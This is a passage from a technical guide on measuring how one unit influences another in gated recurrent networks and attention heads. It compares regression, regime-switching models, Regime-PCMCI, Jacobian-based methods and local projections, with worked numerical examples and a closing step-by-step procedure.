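The line can still be wrong at a particular gate value, especially at the extremes. Suppose a signal passes through two gates that share the value $g$, so its influence is $g^2$, and that $g$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the source. The best-fitting line is $g - 1/6$, which gives an influence of −0.17 when the gates are shut, although the true influence is 0. Adding $g^2 x$ as a predictor, or fitting separate coefficients for several ranges of $g$, would reveal the error.

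For an attention head, the recorded attention weights can replace the whole set of lags. In the earlier example of a head that copies a token from 1 to 50 places back, a VAR with fifty lags explained 2% of the variance. Regressing the output on the sum of earlier activations, each multiplied by its recorded attention weight, gives a coefficient of 1 and explains all the variance. This coefficient describes only the value path, because the regression takes the attention weights as given.

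### Regimes that nobody recorded

Without gates, the researcher has to infer the regimes along with the coefficients. The standard switching linear model has $K$ coefficient matrices and fixed probabilities of moving between regimes. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits it as follows:

1. Choose $K$ and starting values for the matrices, intercepts, noise covariances and switching probabilities.
2. With these values, compute the probability $\gamma_k(t)$ that regime $k$ was active at step $t$, given the entire recording.
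3. Refit each regime by least squares with every step weighted by $\gamma_k(t)$. Without intercepts, the new matrix is
$$A_k = \Big(\sum_t \gamma_k(t)\,x_t x_{t-1}^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_t \gamma_k(t)\,x_{t-1}x_{t-1}^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$
Update the other values in the same weighted way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising. Start again from other values and keep the fit with the highest likelihood, since a single run can stop at a poor solution.

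The weights matter because assigning each step entirely to the regime that fits it better creates spurious influences. Suppose two unconnected units have independent Gaussian activations of variance 1, and the two candidate regimes have equal and opposite influences. The positive regime fits better whenever source and target have the same sign. Refitting on those steps gives a coefficient of +0.64, and the remaining steps give −0.64. If the true influence instead switches randomly between +0.8 and −0.8, the same procedure returns about ±0.98. Even a researcher who knew both coefficients could label only about 71% of the steps in that second system correctly. EM's weights allow for this uncertainty about which regime produced each step.

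Another weakness of the standard model for gated networks is that its switching probabilities depend only on the present regime, whereas an LSTM or GRU computes its gates from the hidden state. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) point out that the standard model can't learn that a switch happens whenever the state enters a particular region. In their extension, the probability of the next regime depends on the preceding state. With two regimes, that probability is $\sigma$ applied to a weighted sum of the state's entries, which is also the formula for an LSTM gate. However, a gate scales a signal by a fraction, while the model picks one regime or the other.

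Linderman and colleagues tested their model on a simulated point that moves around an oval track under four linear rules, with ten noisy signals recorded over 10,000 steps. The model recovered the four rules and the regions where each applied, up to a rotation of the track. New paths generated from a standard switching model didn't resemble the track, because the time spent in each regime didn't depend on the point's position. They fit their model by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws the regimes, states and coefficients from their probability distributions. This works for the standard model, but state-dependent switches make some of the draws intractable, so they add auxiliary random variables to make those draws tractable.

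A smooth-transition VAR may work better where an influence changes gradually, as it did over several steps after "not". In *A Gaussian smooth transition vector autoregressive model*, Lanne and Virolainen (2024) make each step's coefficients a weighted average of the regimes' coefficients, with more weight on a regime when the last few observations are more probable under it. They apply the model to monthly economic data with two regimes, and the weights would be much harder to estimate for hundreds of units.

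### Regime-PCMCI

Regime-PCMCI, the method for which Saggioro and colleagues built the +0.8/−0.8 example, finds the links as well as the regimes. It relies on regimes that last, and alternates between two tasks:

1. Assign the time steps to regimes at random.
2. Run PCMCI on each regime's steps. PCMCI first discards lagged variables that are irrelevant to each target. It then tests each remaining link while controlling for the variables that drive the target and those that drive the source.
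3. Fit the coefficients of the surviving links by least squares, and predict every step of the recording with every regime's model.
4. Reassign the steps so that the total squared prediction error is as small as possible, subject to a limit on the number of switches.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignment stops changing, which took 10 to 20 rounds in their tests. Run everything again from other random assignments and keep the one with the lowest error.

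The limit on switches stops the method from sorting individual steps by the sign of their noise. The researcher has to set both this limit and the number of regimes, although a criterion that penalises extra parameters can help choose the number.

Saggioro and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated recordings of 3,000 steps for each of several systems, with regimes lasting 70 to 100 steps. They gave the method the correct number of regimes and switches. When one variable's influence on another alternated between +0.8 and −0.8, the method assigned 3% of steps to the wrong regime, and the coefficients were off by 0.028 on average. When one variable's influence on itself changed from 0.8 to 0.1, the method misassigned 43% of steps, little better than chance, and the average coefficient error was 0.286.

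A few of those runs found the right regimes, but they didn't have the lowest prediction errors, so a researcher couldn't have picked them out by their fit. This makes the method less promising for gated networks, because a gate that weakens an influence without reversing it produces the difficult kind of change, and a gate that responds to each new token doesn't produce regimes of 70 steps.

### Coefficients that depend on the activations

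Another option is to give up regimes and let a neural network supply the coefficients. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, fit

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Psi_k(x_{t-k})\,x_{t-k} + e_t ,$$

where each $\Psi_k$ is a small neural network that turns the activations at lag $k$ into a full coefficient matrix. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large coefficients and another on changes in the coefficients from one step to the next. If the second penalty forces those changes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary VAR with a penalty on its coefficients.

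One of their tests used the Lorenz 96 system, in which each of 20 variables responds to products of other variables, much as a gated unit does. They scored each method by averaging the share of real links it found and the share of absent links it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. In the more strongly nonlinear version, with 500 steps, a VAR with Granger tests scored 0.585 and their model scored 0.885. In a predator-prey simulation, their model also identified the signs of the links better than a VAR did. Those signs never change, so the test doesn't show whether the model can track a sign reversal.

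They summarize a link's strength by the median absolute value of its coefficient over time, so influences of +0.8 and −0.8 don't cancel. But if the influence is 0.8 on a tenth of the steps and zero on the rest, the median would be zero if the model recovered the coefficients perfectly. The summary would then miss a link that a VAR estimates as 0.08.

The coefficients also may not equal the influences. If a target is the product $x_1x_2$, the model can give $x_1$ the coefficient $x_2$ and $x_2$ a coefficient of zero, or the reverse, or split the product evenly between the two terms. All these versions make the same predictions, so which one is fitted depends on the penalties. In every version, the derivative is $x_2$ for the first unit and $x_1$ for the second, so differentiating the fitted model is better than reading off its coefficients. Layer size is another limit, because a layer of 768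 units would need 589,824 outputs from each $\Psi_k$.

### A switching model trained with the network

All the estimators so far work from recorded activations. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, take the coefficient matrices from the network's own equations. Let $F(h,u)$ be the network's update. Next to the network they run a second system with its own state $a_t$,

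$$a_t - e_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(e_t,u^*)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e_t,u^*)\,(u_t-u^*) ,$$

where $u^*$ is a fixed reference input, usually zero or a constant context signal. The point $e_t$ should be a fixed point of the network, a state that the update leaves almost unchanged. A small auxiliary network chooses it from $a_{t-1}$. Each choice of $e_t$ gives a different linear rule, so the system can switch between a few rules or slide through a continuum of them without extra parameters.

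They train everything at once with a loss that sums four terms: the network's error on its task, the second system's error on the same task, the squared distance between $e_t$ and $F(e_t,u^*)$, and the squared distance between $a_t$ and the network's state $h_t$. The third term makes each $e_t$ nearly a fixed point, and the fourth keeps the second system's state close to the network's.

On a task of remembering three binary signals, the linear system closely followed a 100-unit GRU through entire trials. Linearising an ordinary trained GRU around its nearest fixed points gave larger errors, even though Smith and colleagues restarted the approximation from the GRU's true state at every step. Without the restarts, the errors built up until the approximation diverged from the GRU.

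However, the training changes the network. The GRU trained this way had different fixed points from the ordinary one, and when training started from the ordinary GRU's finished weights, the fixed points moved to the new arrangement. The changes were not dramatic in two other tests, one with an ungated network and one with a model of recordings from a monkey's brain. The method is therefore better suited to building a network that is easy to analyse than to measuring one that already exists.

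The derivatives are evaluated at $e_t$ and $u^*$, not at the network's actual state and input, which also matters for unit-to-unit influence. If the current token opens a gate, the recurrent matrix for that step doesn't reflect that change.

### Holding a gate fixed

Sorting steps by a gate, or adding the gate to a regression, can distort the estimate when the source helps set that gate. One distortion is that the estimate omits influence that passes through the gate and keeps only the influence the source has when the gate is held fixed. Where the source fed only the target's forget gate, for example, the estimate would drop to zero from 0.41, the average total influence.

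The other effect biases both quantities. Let the source $x$ and the current input $u$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the gate depend on their sum. The target is $0.5x + u$ plus noise, so the source's influence is 0.5 at every gate setting. Regressing the target on the source over all steps gives 0.5. But among steps with nearly the same gate value, $x + u$ is nearly constant, so $u$ is lower by 1 whenever $x$ is higher by 1, and the coefficient becomes $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. A coarser split at the gate's midpoint gives about 0.03 in both halves. A real influence nearly disappears from these estimates, and the agreement between the halves looks like evidence that the influence is constant.

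In this example, adding the current input $u$ to the regression returns the coefficient of $x$ to 0.5 at any gate setting. A narrower range of gate values requires more data, because $x$ and $u$ are then more strongly correlated. In an LSTM or GRU, the gates are exact functions of the previous hidden state and the current input, so a researcher who sorts by gate should include both in the regression.

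Conditioning on a gate from before the source's activation avoids the problem, because the source can't change that gate. Winkler makes this choice for economic data and leaves open the case where the shock changes the state that the effect is conditioned on, noting that the effect is then hard to define. In a network, the effect can be defined either way, and conditioning on the earlier gate gives an average of the total influence.

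An earlier gate state is also less informative about the current regime. Suppose the influence is +0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other, independently of the source's value, and the network stays in its regime with probability 0.95. Sorting by the previous regime then gives estimates of +0.72 and −0.72. If the probability of staying is 0.8, the estimates are ±0.48, and if it is 0.5, both are zero. Sorting by an earlier gate also doesn't remove other confounding, because earlier tokens that drive both units will still link them.

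### Several steps ahead

Even correct one-step influences can give wrong answers over several steps. Winkler's example is an outcome $Y$ that responds to an independent shock $X$:

$$Y_t = \rho(S_{t-1})\,Y_{t-1} + a(S_t)\,X_t .$$

The state $S$ is 0 or 1 and stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.80. In state 0, the persistence $\rho$ is 0.85 and the shock's impact $a$ is 0.5. In state 1, $\rho$ is 0.20 and $a$ is 1.5. The response $h$ steps after a shock at step $t$ depends on the path of states and equals $a(S_t)\rho(S_t)\cdots\rho(S_{t+h-1})$.

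A VAR with separate coefficients for each value of $S_{t-1}$ gets the persistence exactly right. Because the impact depends on the next state, the VAR can only estimate its average, which is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.7$ when the earlier state is 0. The researcher then multiplies this impact by the persistence once for each further step, either keeping the state at 0 or averaging over the ways it could move. Winkler's formulas give these values:

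| Steps after the shock | All possible responses | True average | VAR, state kept at 0 | VAR, state allowed to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

With the state kept at 0, the VAR's estimated response lies outside the range of possible responses at all three horizons. When responses are averaged over the true switching probabilities, the estimate is still outside the range after one step. The error arises because large impact occurs together with low persistence, but the VAR averages the two separately before multiplying them. Adding more lags doesn't help. A GRU's update gate creates a similar pairing, since opening it lets in more of the candidate state and keeps less of the old one.

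Local projections avoid the multiplication by regressing $Y_{t+h}$ directly on $X_t$ and $S_{t-1}X_t$ for each horizon $h$. In this example, they recover the true averages in the table. In general, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's guarantee for independent shocks also holds for each value of a two-valued state, provided that the shock is independent of the earlier state too. The estimate then stays within the range of the true effects.

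Winkler's other remedy, the backshifted VAR, keeps the multiplication but always conditions on the state before the shock. It uses $h+1$ VARs, each with separate coefficients for each value of an earlier state. The first uses the state one step back and gives the shock's immediate effect, the second uses the state two steps back, and so on. Multiplying their coefficients in order gives the same answer as the local projection in a long recording, as long as the horizon doesn't exceed the number of lags. The method doesn't require a model of how the state switches.

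In his simulations, modelled on American economic data with 240 observations per series, local projections had the least bias and the most reliable confidence intervals. The backshifted VAR's estimates varied less from sample to sample but became more biased at horizons beyond its four lags.

Both remedies need an independent shock, such as noise added to the source unit while the network runs. The researcher can then group the time steps by the state of the gates just before the noise was added.

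### Exact Jacobians and direct perturbation

A researcher who can run the network can compute one-step influence directly instead of estimating it, using automatic differentiation to get the Jacobian at any recorded state and input. In the coin-toss example, this would give +0.8 or −0.8 at every step, with no noise. Each derivative also holds the other inputs at their actual values, so sorting Jacobians by gate can't create the false reversal that sorting activations did.

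Estimating influence over several steps requires multiplying the Jacobians along each path before averaging, because averaging first would introduce the same error as the VAR. In Winkler's example, the product of the averages is 0.50 after one step and the average of the products is 0.40. Storing every Jacobian can be difficult, since those of a 768-unit layer over 10,000 steps take up about 24 gigabytes at standard precision. Running totals and histograms for each pair of units are usually enough.

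A Jacobian describes only small changes. One can check it by running the step twice, once with a small amount $\delta$ added to the source unit and once with $\delta$ subtracted. Dividing the difference between the two target values by $2\delta$ should give the derivative. Repeating the test with changes as large as the unit's ordinary fluctuations measures the effect at that scale, which can have the opposite sign from the derivative, as in the earlier case where a large rise in the source closed a forget gate that a small rise barely moved. Very large changes can push the network into states it never visits, where the result is weak evidence about its normal operation.

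Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, perturb the inputs of trained forecasting models, including LSTMs. They set one input variable to an extreme value at one time step, usually the largest value it takes in the data, and record how far each later prediction moves from the original. The size of the largest movement gives the strength of a link, and its timing gives the lag. Unlike Smith and colleagues' method, this leaves the trained model unchanged.

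Some of their choices would hide the effects of gates. They always perturb the first time step, reasoning that any other step would give equivalent results if the data are roughly stationary. In a gated network, the relevant gate might be shut at that step. They also discard the sign of each movement and keep only one direction for each pair of variables. To study gates, a researcher should perturb hidden units instead of inputs, at many time steps, and keep the signs.

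For economic models, Lanne and Virolainen recommend comparing the expected future with and without a shock, starting from many moments in the data at which one regime dominated. They do this because computing responses separately for each regime assumes that the regime never switches after the shock. The response may depend on the shock's sign and size as well as on the starting point. They have to simulate these futures from a fitted model, while a neural network researcher can run the network itself.

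### When regression is still worth using

Regression is the only option for brain recordings, and for recorded activations when the researcher can't run the network. Unlike Jacobians, it also measures how well one unit's activity predicts another's in ordinary use, including the part that comes from shared inputs, which may be what a forecaster or someone building a monitor wants. Regression on added noise summarises responses to changes of realistic size in a single number.

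Jacobians are a better starting point than a VAR for mapping direct influence in a network that can be run. A VAR can still be a useful addition, because a large gap between its coefficient and the average Jacobian entry is a sign of confounding, uneven weighting of regimes or curvature.

Whichever method produces the influences, their mean is too little to report. Each of these systems has a mean influence of 0.08, and a long recording would give a VAR coefficient of 0.08 in all of them if the source is independent of the regime:

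| Influence | Standard deviation | Mean size, ignoring sign | Steps with positive influence | Steps with negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 at every step | 0 | 0.08 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 on 10% of steps, otherwise 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 10% | 0% |
| +0.8 on 55% of steps, −0.8 on 45% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 55% | 45% |

The standard deviation and the two shares distinguish the systems. In real networks few derivatives are exactly zero, so calculating the shares requires a threshold, which the researcher should state. A histogram for the most important pairs is better still.

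### A short procedure

1. Decide whether the question is about prediction, total influence or fixed-gate influence.
2. Record the full state, the inputs and the gates. For an LSTM the state includes the cells, and for attention it includes the layer's input and the attention weights.
3. If a VAR already exists, compare its coefficients on high-gate and low-gate steps with the current input included, test the interaction, and regress the squared residuals on the squared sources.
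4. If the network can be run, compute Jacobians over a representative set of steps and confirm a sample of them by perturbation, with both small and ordinary-sized changes.
5. If it can't be run, use recorded gates as interactions, preferably gates from before the source's activation. Infer regimes from the activations only when no gates exist, and first try the method on simulated data with regimes of similar length.
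6. For effects over several steps, multiply Jacobians along each path before averaging, or add noise to the source and use local projections.
7. For each pair of units, report the mean, the standard deviation and the shares of positive and negative influence, both overall and by gate state.
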